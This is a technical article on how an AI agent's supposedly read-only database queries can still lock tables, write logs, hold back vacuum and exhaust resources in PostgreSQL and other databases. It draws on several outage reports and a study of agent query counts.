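Locks also accumulate during a transaction, so an agent that has read `orders`, `customers` and `payments` in one transaction can delay a change to any of them. If a person has to approve the agent's next step, the transaction may stay open while that person is at lunch. PostgreSQL's manual advises against holding transactions open while waiting for user input, because a statement that needs a conflicting lock will by default wait indefinitely.

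PostgreSQL calls such a session "idle in transaction". Programmers often open these transactions without meaning to. For example, psycopg, the usual PostgreSQL library for Python, opens one at the first statement and leaves it open until the program commits, unless the programmer turns on autocommit. A tool server with the default settings could therefore hold locks between its agent's queries even if its code has no BEGIN statement.

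GitLab's *pg xid xmin age alert*, a guide for on-call engineers, lists the symptoms of a long transaction that holds many locks: more queries take over a second, and more reach the 15-second limit and fail. If the symptoms are severe, the guide tells the engineer to intervene immediately. Otherwise, the engineer can watch and wait.

The best fix is for the tool server to run each call in its own transaction and commit before returning the result to the model. If several counts have to agree with each other, the agent can send them together, and the tool server can run them in one REPEATABLE READ transaction. The agent then can't look at one result before choosing the next query within the same snapshot, but that is a minor limitation for the shop. An idle timeout, which ends sessions that leave a transaction open too long, is a useful backup.

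### SELECT statements that lock rows

A plain SELECT doesn't lock rows, but a locking read does. Applications use locking reads when they plan to change a row and want nobody else to change it first. An agent that has read the shop's code might copy the habit:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = 7 FOR UPDATE;
```

Until this transaction ends, nobody else can update, delete or lock customer 7's row. Plain SELECTs can still read it. PostgreSQL has four strengths of row lock:

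| Form | What other transactions can't do to the row |
|---|---|
| FOR UPDATE | update it, delete it or lock it in any way |
| FOR NO KEY UPDATE | the same, except that they can take FOR KEY SHARE |
| FOR SHARE | update or delete it, or take either of the two locks above |
| FOR KEY SHARE | delete it, change its key or take FOR UPDATE |

The weakest form exists for foreign keys, the rules that make a value in one table refer to an existing row in another. When the checkout inserts an order for customer 7, PostgreSQL takes FOR KEY SHARE on the customer's row so that nobody can delete the customer before the order is saved. The agent's FOR UPDATE therefore blocks new orders from customer 7. If each order also referred to a row in a small `currencies` table, `SELECT * FROM currencies FOR UPDATE` would block every new order in the shop.

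Locking reads can also cause deadlocks. If the agent locks order 1001 and then tries to lock 1002, while a refund job has locked 1002 and is trying to lock 1001, neither can continue. PostgreSQL detects this and aborts one of the two transactions, but the manual says not to rely on which one it aborts, so the refund may fail.

In PostgreSQL, all four forms require SELECT permission on the table and UPDATE permission on at least one of its columns, so a SELECT-only role can't use them. But if an administrator lets the agent update a single column, such as one for its own notes, the agent can lock every row in the table. PostgreSQL also rejects all four forms on ordinary tables in a read-only transaction.

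A READ ONLY transaction still allows LOCK TABLE. An agent whose account may update `orders` can open one and run `LOCK TABLE orders`, which takes an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock by default and blocks even plain SELECTs. A SELECT-only role can take only an ACCESS SHARE lock this way. The account's permissions therefore matter more than the transaction's mode for protecting against locks.

### MySQL, SQL Server and Oracle

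The same account permissions allow more in other databases. The table shows what an agent could lock with permission only to read `orders`.

| Database | Lock taken by a plain SELECT | Locking reads with read permission only | In a read-only transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | weak table lock until the transaction ends | none | refuses locking reads, allows LOCK TABLE if the account has permission |
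| MySQL | metadata lock until the transaction ends | FOR SHARE | refuses FOR UPDATE, allows FOR SHARE |
| SQL Server | shared locks, usually released during the query | any, through lock hints | no such mode |
| Oracle | no row or table lock | FOR UPDATE and LOCK TABLE with SELECT, neither with READ | refuses FOR UPDATE, allows LOCK TABLE |

**MySQL** protects a table's structure with metadata locks. A SELECT takes a shared lock and holds it until the transaction ends, while ALTER TABLE needs an exclusive lock for at least part of its work. A waiting ALTER TABLE blocks later queries, so the 20-minute example has much the same result as in PostgreSQL. The waiting sessions show the status "Waiting for table metadata lock" and by default wait for up to a year.

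MySQL's permissions for locking reads are looser. FOR UPDATE requires the UPDATE, DELETE or LOCK TABLES privilege as well as SELECT. Since version 8.0.22, FOR SHARE requires only SELECT, and a read-only transaction doesn't refuse it:

```sql
START TRANSACTION READ ONLY;
SELECT id FROM orders WHERE refund_reason = 'damaged' FOR SHARE;
```

When a query uses FOR SHARE, InnoDB, MySQL's default storage engine, locks every row it examines, not just the ones it returns. If `refund_reason` has no index, it examines the whole table. At the default isolation level, it also locks the gaps between rows, which blocks inserts into them. The agent therefore blocks all checkouts until it commits, even though its account and transaction are both read-only. A tool server for MySQL should reject FOR SHARE and its older form, LOCK IN SHARE MODE.

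In **SQL Server**, readers and writers wait for each other by default. A SELECT takes shared locks on rows or pages as it reads them, and these conflict with the exclusive locks of an UPDATE. A report on `orders` can briefly hold up a payment, and an uncommitted payment can hold up the report. The query normally releases each shared lock soon after reading the row or page, so an open transaction that has only read usually holds none, unlike in PostgreSQL or MySQL. Administrators can turn on READ_COMMITTED_SNAPSHOT, which lets readers use older row versions instead. It is on by default in Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud service.

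SQL Server has no FOR UPDATE for ordinary queries, but it accepts hints about which locks to take. `SELECT count(*) FROM orders WITH (TABLOCKX)` takes an exclusive lock on the whole table, and the account needs only SELECT permission to run it. Inside a transaction, the lock lasts until the transaction ends.

**Oracle** had the same problem with its SELECT privilege, which lets an account run `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` and even `LOCK TABLE orders IN EXCLUSIVE MODE`. In 2014, Oracle added a READ privilege that allows queries but neither of those statements. An agent's account should have READ instead of SELECT, because Oracle's read-only transactions reject `FOR UPDATE` but still allow `LOCK TABLE`. Many older reporting accounts probably still have SELECT, since the new privilege didn't change existing grants.

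### Advisory locks

Applications can also use PostgreSQL to lock things that aren't tables or rows. An advisory lock is a number that one session can hold at a time, and the application decides what it means. The shop's nightly refund job might call `pg_advisory_lock(42)` when it starts, so that two copies never run together. If the agent runs `SELECT pg_advisory_lock(42)`, the refund job waits.

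By default, every role can call this function, and read-only transactions allow it. The lock belongs to the session, so it remains after a ROLLBACK. With a connection pool, the agent may return its connection while the session still holds the lock, and later users of that connection would not know to release it.

The number of locks taken can also be a surprise. PostgreSQL's manual gives an example close to this one:

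```sql
SELECT pg_advisory_lock(id) FROM orders WHERE id > 12345 LIMIT 100;
```

PostgreSQL may call the function before it applies the LIMIT, so the session can end up holding unintended locks. Without a LIMIT, the query could use up the fixed amount of memory that advisory locks share with ordinary locks, and the server might then be unable to grant any locks at all. A server with the default settings and 100 connections has room for roughly ten thousand locks, far fewer than the shop's 40 million orders. The agent's query would fail with an out-of-memory error, but its session would keep the locks it already had, and other users' queries could fail until the agent disconnected.

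PostgreSQL 19 raises the default for `max_locks_per_transaction`, the setting that controls this memory, from 64 to 128. This doesn't add capacity, because version 19 also changes how PostgreSQL allocates the memory. Anyone who set their own value needs to double it to keep the same capacity.

Revoking PUBLIC's permission to call the advisory lock functions removes the risk, but administrators then have to grant that permission to the applications that use the functions. In MySQL, any account can call a similar function, `GET_LOCK()`.

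### Shared row locks and the Metronome outages

Row locks caused a much larger failure at Metronome, a company that calculates bills for other companies' usage-based products. Its main PostgreSQL database, which held about 30 terabytes, stopped accepting writes four times in May 2025. Two Metronome engineers, Andrew Johnson and Nate Brennand, explained the cause in the Postgres FM podcast episode *MultiXact member space exhaustion*.

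PostgreSQL doesn't keep row locks in the shared memory it uses for table locks, because a query can lock millions of rows. Marek's *Where PostgreSQL stores row locks* describes how it writes them into the row itself. The row has space for only one transaction's ID, so when two or more transactions share a lock on the row, PostgreSQL stores the ID of a list of transactions, called a MultiXact. The transactions on the list are its members.

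PostgreSQL never edits these lists. When a third transaction joins, PostgreSQL writes a new list with three members, and the old list with two keeps its space until vacuum can remove it. If five transactions lock the same row one after another while all of them remain open, PostgreSQL writes lists of 2, 3, 4 and 5 members, or 14 entries in all. For *m* transactions, the total is

*m*(*m* + 1)/2 − 1

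so the space grows roughly with the square of the number of transactions. Before version 19, PostgreSQL numbered the entries with 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion. The speakers on the podcast used a limit of 2 billion and calculated that some 63,000 overlapping transactions would reach it. The episode's notes correct the limit to about 4 billion, which raises the figure to about 93,000.

As Brennand pointed out, a steady stream of transactions can use up the space if each new one overlaps with earlier ones, even though no ordinary server has 93,000 open at once. PostgreSQL leaves most finished transactions out of the next list, so with 100 open at any time, each new lock adds a list of about 100 entries. At that rate, 43 million inserts would use up the space if vacuum removed nothing along the way.

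Metronome was moving its invoices to a new table at the time, running many single-row inserts in parallel. Each new row referred to several small tables through foreign keys. For example, every invoice in dollars pointed to the same row for US dollars, so the transactions inserting those invoices shared a lock on that row.

**The engineers attributed these locks to foreign-key checks on inserts, not to reads**, although Brennand told Postgres FM that this was "a little hard to confirm" because PostgreSQL offered no direct count of the entries. The evidence that the lists ran out of space is stronger. Johnson noticed that emergency vacuums were starting at about 200 million MultiXacts, although the threshold was set to 400 million. Johnson then found a second threshold in PostgreSQL's source code, based on the number of members, and matching warnings in the company's logs. Tianzhou (2025),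 in *Postgres 19 Feature Preview*, adds that the company's monitoring had shown less than half of the available MultiXact numbers in use, and that recovery took hours of vacuuming.

After the first outage, the team didn't yet understand the cause and restarted the migration five days later with somewhat fewer parallel inserts. Inserting around 200 rows per transaction and dropping the foreign keys to the small tables that rarely change eventually helped.

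A SELECT can create the same lists if it locks the rows it reads. In *Add pg_stat_multixact view for multixact membership usage monitoring*, Johnson tested a proposed monitoring view by having 100 connections run SELECT ... FOR SHARE on the same rows for five minutes, to produce list members as quickly as possible. A PostgreSQL role with only SELECT permission can't run FOR SHARE, which also needs UPDATE permission.

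It is less clear whether an agent's long transaction could make the problem worse by delaying the clean-up. Vacuum has to reclaim the entries in order, starting with the oldest, so one old transaction can hold up everything after it. Johnson thought on the podcast that a simple SELECT "probably" couldn't do this, and that the transaction would have to be a member of a MultiXact itself.

*5 Wrong Hypotheses about PostgreSQL Multi-Transaction Locks* (Byrum, 2026) describes several years of trouble with a busy database in which inserts shared locks through foreign keys. At first, the team could end each lockup by terminating the longest-running transactions. Later that stopped working, and they had to shut down the whole application for a few minutes, but the lockup returned ten minutes after the restart. In the slides that USENIX published, Byrum blames one later lockup on a 13-minute transaction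 that kept vacuum from cleaning up, but doesn't say whether the transaction was only reading. Other lockups happened with no long transactions, so keeping transactions short is sensible but may not prevent every lockup.

Version 19 uses 64-bit numbers for the entries, which in practice removes the limit that Metronome reached. The change doesn't necessarily fix lockups like Byrum's, where sessions waited to look up members in a small cache long before the space ran out.

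## Account for what a finished or long-running read leaves behind

A query can affect other users after it has released its locks and returned its result. PostgreSQL often changes the pages that a SELECT reads, usually to save later queries some work. These changes are mostly harmless unless the query is the first to read a lot of new data. A read can also push other users' data out of memory, which may slow their queries for several minutes. Reads that last for hours are the most likely to cause an outage, because PostgreSQL can't clean up old row versions while they run.

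### Marks that save later readers a lookup

Each row version in PostgreSQL stores the number of the transaction that created it and of any transaction that replaced or deleted it. A query reading the row has to check whether those transactions committed. PostgreSQL records this in separate files, and Paquier, a PostgreSQL developer, calls the checks expensive. The first query to look up a transaction's status therefore saves the result in the row as a hint bit, which later queries read instead.

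Suppose the shop imports 40 million archived orders overnight and the agent counts them in the morning. If vacuum hasn't reached the table yet, the count may set a hint bit on every row and so change every page, but a second count changes nothing. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, saw this pattern on a table of 500 million rows. After the first count, the writing stopped and repeat counts took a steady 110 seconds, much less than the first.

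The effect is usually smaller on a table that people query all day. Garnashevich and Lane, in *EXPLAIN BUFFERS*, discussed a SELECT that "dirtied" 44,820 pages, meaning it changed them in memory and PostgreSQL would have to write them to disk later. At 8 kB per page, that is about 370 MB. But the query accessed pages 14.5 million times, and only about 0.3% of those accesses dirtied a page. Lane attributed the changes to hint bits on recently committed rows.

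### Old row versions that a SELECT removes

PostgreSQL can also remove dead row versions from a page while a SELECT is reading it, which is called pruning. According to boringSQL, a site about PostgreSQL's internals, this happens when no running transaction still needs the old versions and less than roughly 10% of the page's space is free. PostgreSQL also prunes a page if an earlier update couldn't find room on it. *Starting small*, a set of PostgreSQL Europe conference slides, shows a `SELECT COUNT(*)` pruning a table that fits on a single page.

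Pruning makes room for later updates on the same page, but it doesn't remove index entries, so the table still needs vacuum. In version 19, a SELECT can also set all-visible marks while pruning. Plageman (2026) explained in *Allow on-access pruning to set pages all-visible* that these marks also let PostgreSQL answer more queries from an index alone. A SELECT can now set them on newly inserted pages too, so the first count of the imported orders may write more in version 19 than before, and vacuum may write less afterwards.

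A SELECT-only role and a read-only transaction both allow all of this. There is no reason to prevent it, since another query or vacuum would eventually have to do the same work.

### Why checksums turn these changes into log writes

Hint bits didn't originally need to go into the write-ahead log, because PostgreSQL can always look up the answer again. They do need to be logged when PostgreSQL uses checksums, which are short numbers stored with each page to detect damage. If the power fails while the disk is writing a page, the disk may end up with half of the new version and half of the old one. Losing a few hint bits would do no harm, but the checksum would no longer match and PostgreSQL would report the page as damaged.

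So it can repair such a page, PostgreSQL copies the whole page into the log the first time the page changes after a checkpoint. A checkpoint is the point at which PostgreSQL has written all earlier changes to the data files, and by default one starts at least every five minutes. Setting a single hint bit can therefore add up to 8 kB to the log. The hint bit adds nothing if the page has already changed since the last checkpoint, because the log already has a copy.

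At about 200 bytes per row, the 40 million imported orders fill roughly a million pages. If a checkpoint has passed since the import, the agent's first count could write up to 8 GB of log, before any compression. Replicas and backup archives also receive that log.

Users have seen SELECT queries write to the log. DalPozzo and Moran (2017), in *WAL being written during SELECT *, query*, discussed a 10 GB table on which a SELECT wrote many log files the first time it ran and none on repeats. Pang and Albe (2024), in *select statements have many shared_blks_dirtied and written*, discussed queries that logged many full pages just after a checkpoint.

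Logging for hint bits will become more common, because PostgreSQL (2025) turned checksums on by default for new installations in version 18. An upgraded server normally keeps its old setting, which `SHOW data_checksums` displays. In August, the developer Andrey Borodin proposed a way to log less for hint bits. In *Reduce WAL volume for heap tuple hint bits*, van de Meent (2026) objected that an interrupted write can leave garbage on the page, and that PostgreSQL can repair the page only from a full copy.

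An administrator who has installed the `pg_stat_statements` extension can see which SELECTs have written the most:

```sql
SELECT query, calls, shared_blks_dirtied, wal_fpi,
       pg_size_pretty(wal_bytes) AS wal
FROM pg_stat_statements
WHERE query ILIKE 'select%'
ORDER BY wal_bytes DESC
LIMIT 10;
```

`wal_fpi` counts the full-page copies. A query with a high `wal` figure but few full-page copies may be calling a function that writes.

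### What other databases write during a read

**Oracle** has a mechanism similar to hint bits, called delayed block cleanout. When a large transaction commits, Oracle leaves some blocks (its word for pages) without a record that the changes are final. The next session to read such a block adds that record, even if it is only running a SELECT, and this adds to Oracle's redo log. As in PostgreSQL, the first report after a big import is slower than the second.

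**SQL Server** uses statistics, which summarize the values in a column, to choose a query plan. If the agent filters on a column that has none, SQL Server samples the table and saves new statistics before it runs the query. It does this by default, and the agent's account needs no permission to create anything. SQL Server also refreshes outdated statistics during a SELECT. It may then choose new plans, usually but not always better ones, for other people's queries on the same table.

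**MySQL** normally recalculates a table's statistics in the background after writes have changed about 10% of its rows. But reading table sizes from `information_schema`, as the agent probably will in an unfamiliar database, can also cause a write. If the saved figures are more than a day old, MySQL fetches current ones and, unless the server is in read-only mode, stores them in its own system tables.

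**Cassandra** keeps copies of each row on several machines, and these copies can get out of step. When a read compares copies from more than one machine and finds differences, Cassandra merges them and sends the newest values to the machines that were behind. By default, the reader waits for this read repair to finish. The repair is useful because it restores data that customers had already written, but scanning data that has gone unrepaired for a long time can cause a lot of writes. A read that uses only one machine doesn't trigger this repair because it has no other copy to compare.

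**Redis** lets applications set an expiry time on a key, but an expired key may stay in memory until a client requests it. Redis then deletes the key and tells its replicas to do the same, so the agent's `GET` can trigger the deletion of an expired key. An application that listens for Redis's expiry events could notice, because Redis sends the event when it deletes the key, which may be some time after the key expires.

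### Pages pushed out of memory

Databases keep recently used pages in memory because reading them from disk takes far longer. An agent that reads a lot of old data can push the pages that customers' queries need out of memory. After the agent's query finishes, the customers' next queries have to read those pages from disk.

PostgreSQL's small ring of memory slots prevents much of this when a query scans a large table from start to finish. But PostgreSQL uses the ring only for tables larger than a quarter of its shared memory, so scans of several medium-sized tables can together still fill that memory. Index scans don't use the ring at all. The index scan that Garnashevich and Lane discussed brought in pages 6.2 million times, or about 50 GB in total. The ring also doesn't protect the operating system's own cache, which PostgreSQL normally reads through.

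If the shop loses 8 GB of useful pages this way and its disk can handle 3,000 reads per second, reloading those million pages takes at least five and a half minutes. In practice, the most popular pages are reloaded first, so customers would notice most of the slowdown in the first minute or two.

MySQL's InnoDB puts a newly read page in the less protected part of its cache and moves it to the main part only if something reads it again at least a second later. One pass through an old table therefore does little damage to the cache, but an agent that repeats the report with small variations could still displace other pages. Oracle often reads large tables directly into the session's private memory, bypassing the shared cache.

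### A four-hour report and 72 million dead row versions

Suppose the agent starts a report that takes four hours, on a day when a sale has the shop updating 5,000 rows per second. Every update leaves a dead row version behind:

5,000 × 60 × 60 × 4 = 72,000,000

Vacuum can't remove these versions while the report is running, even though the report doesn't need most of them. If an order changes three times during the second hour, the report needs only the version from before it started, and nobody needs the two between that version and the current one. PostgreSQL keeps them all because it computes a single cutoff from the oldest snapshot still in use and retains every version replaced or deleted after it, rather than checking each version against each snapshot. The total could be somewhat below 72 million, because vacuum can still remove rows left by transactions that rolled back.

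The cutoff applies to all ordinary tables in the database, so a slow query on a table of old newsletters would have the same effect on `orders` as the report. The forgotten query at Render, which ran for over four hours, would also have held up vacuum. Fritz lists worse performance for all queries among the dangers of an open transaction.

At 200 bytes each, 72 million dead versions take up 14.4 GB, not counting their index entries. If they were all in `orders`, the table would grow from 8 GB to more than 22 GB. Queries also slow down while the report is still running, because they have to skip the dead versions. The slowdown is worst for a row that changes constantly, such as the stock count of a popular product. At ten updates per second, it would have 144,000 versions after four hours, and a customer's query might have to go through many of them to find the current one.

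Once the report finishes, vacuum can remove the dead versions, but the table usually stays at 22 GB. According to the *Routine Vacuuming* page of the PostgreSQL manual, vacuum marks the space as free for new rows and returns only space at the very end of the table to the operating system. Until recently, shrinking the table with PostgreSQL's own tools meant running `VACUUM FULL`, which takes an `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE` lock and would stop the shop. PostgreSQL 19 adds `REPACK (CONCURRENTLY)`, which rebuilds a table while other sessions read and write it.

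Vacuum's own output shows the problem while it is happening. CYBERTEC gives an example in which `VACUUM (VERBOSE)` reported that 50,000 dead row versions "cannot be removed yet". This query, adapted from the same article, lists the sessions responsible, with the oldest first:

```sql
SELECT pid, application_name, state,
       age(backend_xmin) AS snapshot_age,
       age(backend_xid)  AS transaction_age,
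       now() - xact_start AS open_for
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE coalesce(backend_xid, backend_xmin) IS NOT NULL
ORDER BY greatest(age(backend_xid), age(backend_xmin)) DESC;
```

Both ages count transactions, not seconds. If no session looks old, the cause may be an abandoned replication slot, an unfinished prepared transaction, or a long query on a replica that reports its snapshots to the primary.

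Other databases store old row versions elsewhere, so a long read causes different problems. Oracle keeps them in a separate undo area and may eventually reuse the space, which protects the shop's database but makes the agent's long query fail with a "snapshot too old" error. PostgreSQL had a setting with a similar effect but removed it in version 17. MySQL keeps the old versions for as long as the reader needs them, so its undo files grow. When readers use row versions, SQL Server normally stores them in `tempdb`, a work area shared by all databases on the server, so one long transaction can use up the space for all of them.

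### When an open transaction holds a snapshot

An open transaction keeps its table locks until it ends, but it may not keep its snapshot. At the default READ COMMITTED level, a transaction that has only read data has a snapshot only while a statement is running or a cursor is open (Goti and Albe, *Database Horizon*, 2022). Under the stricter levels, it keeps its first snapshot until it ends (interdb.jp, *Transaction Snapshot*).

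| State of the agent's transaction | Holds table locks | Holds back vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| READ COMMITTED, query running | yes | yes |
| READ COMMITTED, idle after a read | yes | no |
| READ COMMITTED, idle with an open cursor | yes | yes |
| REPEATABLE READ or SERIALIZABLE, after the first query | yes | yes |
| any level, after changing something | yes | yes |

In the last row, the transaction holds back vacuum because PostgreSQL has given it a transaction number. A transaction also gets a number when an agent creates a temporary table in it, so leaving that transaction idle can stop clean-up across the database.

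A user who wrote to Albe found in a test that vacuum could clean up a table while a READ COMMITTED transaction that had only run a SELECT sat idle, but not when the transaction used REPEATABLE READ. An agent that keeps a transaction open while it reasons for ten minutes between queries can therefore block schema changes at either level, but can hold back vacuum only at REPEATABLE READ. MySQL uses REPEATABLE READ by default, so an idle transaction there holds back clean-up after its first ordinary SELECT.

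For a long report at the default isolation level, the tool server can run one query per day of data instead of one for the whole year. Vacuum's cutoff can then move forward after each query. The totals may be slightly inconsistent because orders can change between queries, but that hardly matters for a count of last year's refunds.

### Buildkite's report and the writes that followed

On July 27, 2021, a reporting query caused an outage after it had finished. Buildkite runs automated builds and tests for software teams, and its main database is PostgreSQL. Buildkite's *Increased timeouts and errors* (2021) gives the sequence, in UTC:

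- **04:17:45.** A routine, long-running reporting query on the primary finished. A large volume of WAL writes followed and used up much of the disk's capacity, so many customer queries had to wait.
- **04:22:30.** The WAL writes ended.
- **04:25:00.** The database was back to normal.

During the nearly eight minutes, up to 41% of customer requests failed, mostly because they timed out, and others were much slower than usual. Buildkite called the writes "expected" but didn't name the mechanism behind them.

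The log writes are more likely to have come from delayed clean-up than from hint bits, though this is still an inference. A query sets hint bits as it reads each page, so most of the resulting log writes should have come while the report was still running. The query may instead have held back clean-up for its whole duration. When it ended, vacuum and the customers' own queries could start to remove the accumulated row versions, and each page they changed could add a full copy to the log. Automatic vacuum limits its own disk use by default, but pruning by ordinary queries has no such limit. Another possible cause is that the reporting job saved its results to a table at the end.

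Whichever it was, canceling the query at 04:18 would have been too late. Anyone looking for the cause in a list of running queries wouldn't have found the report, and if an agent had run it, the agent's tool server would have logged a success. Buildkite decided not to run such reports on its primary again and looked into moving more reporting to separate machines.

### Running out of transaction numbers

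If a snapshot stays open for days, PostgreSQL can eventually stop accepting writes to prevent a failure called wraparound. PostgreSQL numbers transactions with 32 bits, which gives about 4 billion values, and then starts again from the beginning. It treats the 2 billion numbers before any given transaction as past and the 2 billion after it as future. A row created more than 2 billion transactions ago would therefore be treated as future, and queries would no longer see it.

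Vacuum prevents transaction ID wraparound by marking old rows as frozen, so they count as older than every transaction. But it can't freeze rows newer than its cutoff, and an old snapshot keeps that cutoff from moving forward.

Plain reads don't use up transaction numbers, but updates do. If each of the shop's 5,000 updates per second is its own transaction, they use 72 million numbers during the four-hour report, less than 4% of the 2 billion available. At that rate, they would use all 2 billion in about four and a half days. The report finishes long before then, but a REPEATABLE READ transaction that an agent leaves open before a long weekend could last that long.

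PostgreSQL stops assigning new transaction numbers when fewer than 3 million remain. Transactions already in progress can continue, but new ones can only read. The agent would keep answering the manager's questions while every checkout failed. Version 19 warns when 100 million numbers remain, up from 40 million in earlier versions. At the shop's rate, that gives its administrators more than five hours to react instead of two.

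To recover, PostgreSQL's manual says an administrator should finish or roll back old prepared transactions, end long-running transactions, drop abandoned replication slots and then run VACUUM in the affected database. In some older versions, the error message advises stopping the server and vacuuming in single-user mode, but the manual says this is neither necessary nor desirable.

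## Estimate the load of one query and of many agents

A query that takes only weak locks and changes almost nothing in the database can still slow the shop down, because it runs on the same machine as the checkout. It uses processor time, disk bandwidth, memory, temporary storage and a connection. PostgreSQL has no built-in way to give a checkout priority over a report.

### What one query uses

Suppose the manager wants to know which customers keep buying the same products, and the agent sends this:

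```sql
SELECT c.email, p.name, count(*) AS purchases
FROM orders o
JOIN customers c ON c.id = o.customer_id
JOIN products p ON p.id = o.product_id
GROUP BY c.email, p.name
ORDER BY purchases DESC;
```

The query needs every order, so PostgreSQL has to read the whole table. At 40 million rows and 8 GB, that takes 20 seconds on a disk that delivers 400 MB per second, and any customer's query that needs the disk competes with it. The query also uses the processor. At the speed CYBERTEC measured on its own table, counting 40 million rows takes about nine seconds, and matching each order with a customer and a product takes longer. One PostgreSQL process can keep one processor core busy. PostgreSQL may start up to two parallel workers by default for a large query, so this report could occupy three cores.

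The main memory setting, `work_mem`, is easy to misread. It limits how much memory one step of a query may use for sorting or for hashing, which means building a lookup table in memory. A query can have many such steps. The default is 4 MB, and a hash step may use twice the setting. Suppose the shop's administrator once raised it to 64 MB to speed up some reports. The agent's query could have three hash steps, two for the joins and one for the grouping, followed by a sort:

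3 × 128 MB + 64 MB = 448 MB

Each parallel worker has its own allowance, so with two workers the worst case is about 1.3 GB, or 21 times the configured value. Few queries use that much, because PostgreSQL allocates the memory only as needed. But if a single report uses up the machine's memory, Linux may kill one of PostgreSQL's processes. PostgreSQL then disconnects every session, including those handling checkouts, and restarts in case the killed process corrupted the memory they share.

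When a step needs more than its memory allowance, PostgreSQL writes the excess to temporary files. To sort 8 GB of rows in 64 MB of memory, it writes sorted pieces to disk, then reads them back and merges them, which adds at least 8 GB of writes and 8 GB of reads. These files normally share a disk with the tables and the write-ahead log, and by default PostgreSQL doesn't limit their size. If they fill the disk, the checkout can't save orders. Queries can write these files even under a SELECT-only role or in a read-only transaction.

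PostgreSQL deletes the files when the query ends, so anyone who checks afterwards may find plenty of free space. An administrator can list them while the query is running:

```sql
SELECT name, pg_size_pretty(size) AS file_size
FROM pg_ls_tmpdir()
ORDER BY size DESC;
```

Each file name contains the ID of the process that created the file, which identifies the session in `pg_stat_activity`. The list leaves out files that parallel workers share.

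Each connection also uses some memory, usually a few megabytes. Its process caches the structure of every table it has used, so if an agent explores thousands of tables in one session, memory use keeps growing until the session closes.

### Why LIMIT may not shorten the work

Many tool servers add something like `LIMIT 100` to every query. This keeps the result small enough for the model to read, but it restricts only the number of rows that PostgreSQL returns. How many it has to read first depends on the query:

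| Query on `orders` | What PostgreSQL reads |
|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM orders LIMIT 10` | the first page or so |
| `... ORDER BY total DESC LIMIT 10`, no index on `total` | every row, to find the ten largest |
| `... WHERE refund_reason = 'recalled' LIMIT 10`, no index and no such refund | every row, looking for a match |
| `SELECT customer_id, count(*) ... GROUP BY customer_id LIMIT 10` | usually every row, because any order could belong to one of the ten customers |

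An index on `total` would fix the second query, because PostgreSQL could start at the largest value and stop after ten rows. The forgotten query at Render ran for hours despite its `LIMIT 1`.

### One slow command in Redis

PostgreSQL can run other queries alongside a slow one, but Redis, which many shops use for login sessions and shopping carts, executes commands one at a time on a single thread. Newer versions of Redis use extra threads to receive requests and send replies, but not to run ordinary commands.

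An agent looking for open carts might send `KEYS cart:*`, which compares every key in the database with the pattern. If Redis checks a million keys in 40 milliseconds, 40 million take 1.6 seconds, and no other client gets an answer in that time. If the shop normally sends 50,000 commands per second, 80,000 are waiting by the end. An administrator can't stop the command, because the order to stop it would have to wait too. `SCAN` does the same job in small batches and lets other commands run in between, so a tool server should offer `SCAN` and refuse `KEYS`.

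### The MIT Learn outage

MIT Open Learning's *20260324 mitlearn outage* (2026) describes how a change meant to speed up MIT Learn, a website for finding MIT's courses and other learning material, took the site down for an afternoon on March 24, 2026. The lists of learning resources had been slow to load, and a monitoring tool had pointed to a query that fetched every recorded page view just to count them. An engineer moved the counting into the main database query. The team's two most senior engineers reviewed the change carefully, and it caused no problems on developers' machines or on the pre-release system, where the amount of data and the load were very different from production.

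The engineer later traced at least part of the problem to an automatic count. The site's web framework, Django REST Framework, returns long lists one page at a time, along with the total number of items. To get the total, it wraps the entire query in a `SELECT COUNT(*)`. With invented table names, the result would look roughly like this:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM (
  SELECT r.id, count(v.id) AS views
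  FROM resources r
  LEFT JOIN view_events v ON v.resource_id = r.id
  GROUP BY r.id
) AS everything;
```

The total doesn't depend on how often anyone viewed a resource, but PostgreSQL still has to match all the views to resources and group them. Limiting the page to ten or twenty rows doesn't reduce this work, because the framework needs the total for the whole list.

The trouble began at about 2:35 p.m. Eastern time:

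- **2:54.** An engineer reported the outage. The team suspected a separate search database, and then a backup that someone had just made.
- **3:03.** They found that the production database had used up all its storage. Ten minutes later, they saw that the server was thrashing its temporary files.
- **3:17.** The author of the change was now sure that it was the cause and said they would roll it back.
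- **4:31.** A colleague declared the database stable. Twenty minutes later, the site was still returning errors.
- **4:59.** The colleague deleted the read replica so that the server could clear the log it was keeping, and at 5:08 dropped a replication slot as well. Dropping the slot had little effect.
- **5:38.** The colleague ran `VACUUM ANALYZE` to reclaim space. It may have done more harm than good, because it set off further queries while requests were still piling up at the disk.
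- **6:23.** A backup finished, and with advice from Amazon's support staff the colleague ended every query that had been running for more than ten minutes. A minute later, the disk had recovered.

That makes three and a half hours from the first report, although MIT Open Learning's summary gives the length as 3 hours and 35 seconds.

Rolling back the code stops an application from sending more copies of a bad query, but the copies already running continue and keep their temporary files. This would explain why the earlier remedies helped so little. Deleting a replica or a slot frees log files, and vacuum frees dead row versions, but much of the space was probably taken up by temporary files, which only ending the queries could remove. It isn't clear how many of the queries the colleague ended at 6:23 came from the faulty release.

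The permanent fix was to store each resource's view count in a dedicated column. Response times fell from about 13–15 seconds to 150–200 milliseconds. Amazon recommended testing changes on a realistic amount of data and logging large temporary files. It also suggested considering a higher `work_mem`, but warned that this could make the server run out of memory instead.

The query came from a web application, not an agent. But two senior engineers had read it before it ran, and nobody reads most of the queries an agent writes.

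### How many queries an agent sends

An analyst who knows the shop's database might answer the manager's question with one query, but an agent often has to find out first which tables exist and what they contain. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues at Berkeley measured this in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), using o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They gave the model 22 tasks that each needed data from two separate databases, and had it attempt each task twice. About half of the 44 attempts produced the right answer. The researchers labeled each action by hand, then collected another 44 attempts with a hint in the prompt, such as which column held the relevant information.

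| Average queries per attempt | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring tables | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| Exploring particular columns | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Trying part of the final query | 4.28 | 2.71 |
| Trying the whole query | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| All SQL queries | 12.67 | 10.38 |

Only about one query in ten tried to answer the whole question. The others could still put a heavy load on the database. Exploring a column includes listing its distinct values, and on the shop's database `SELECT DISTINCT refund_reason FROM orders` reads all 40 million rows unless an index helps. Hints reduced the total by 18%, so a good description of the tables can also reduce load.

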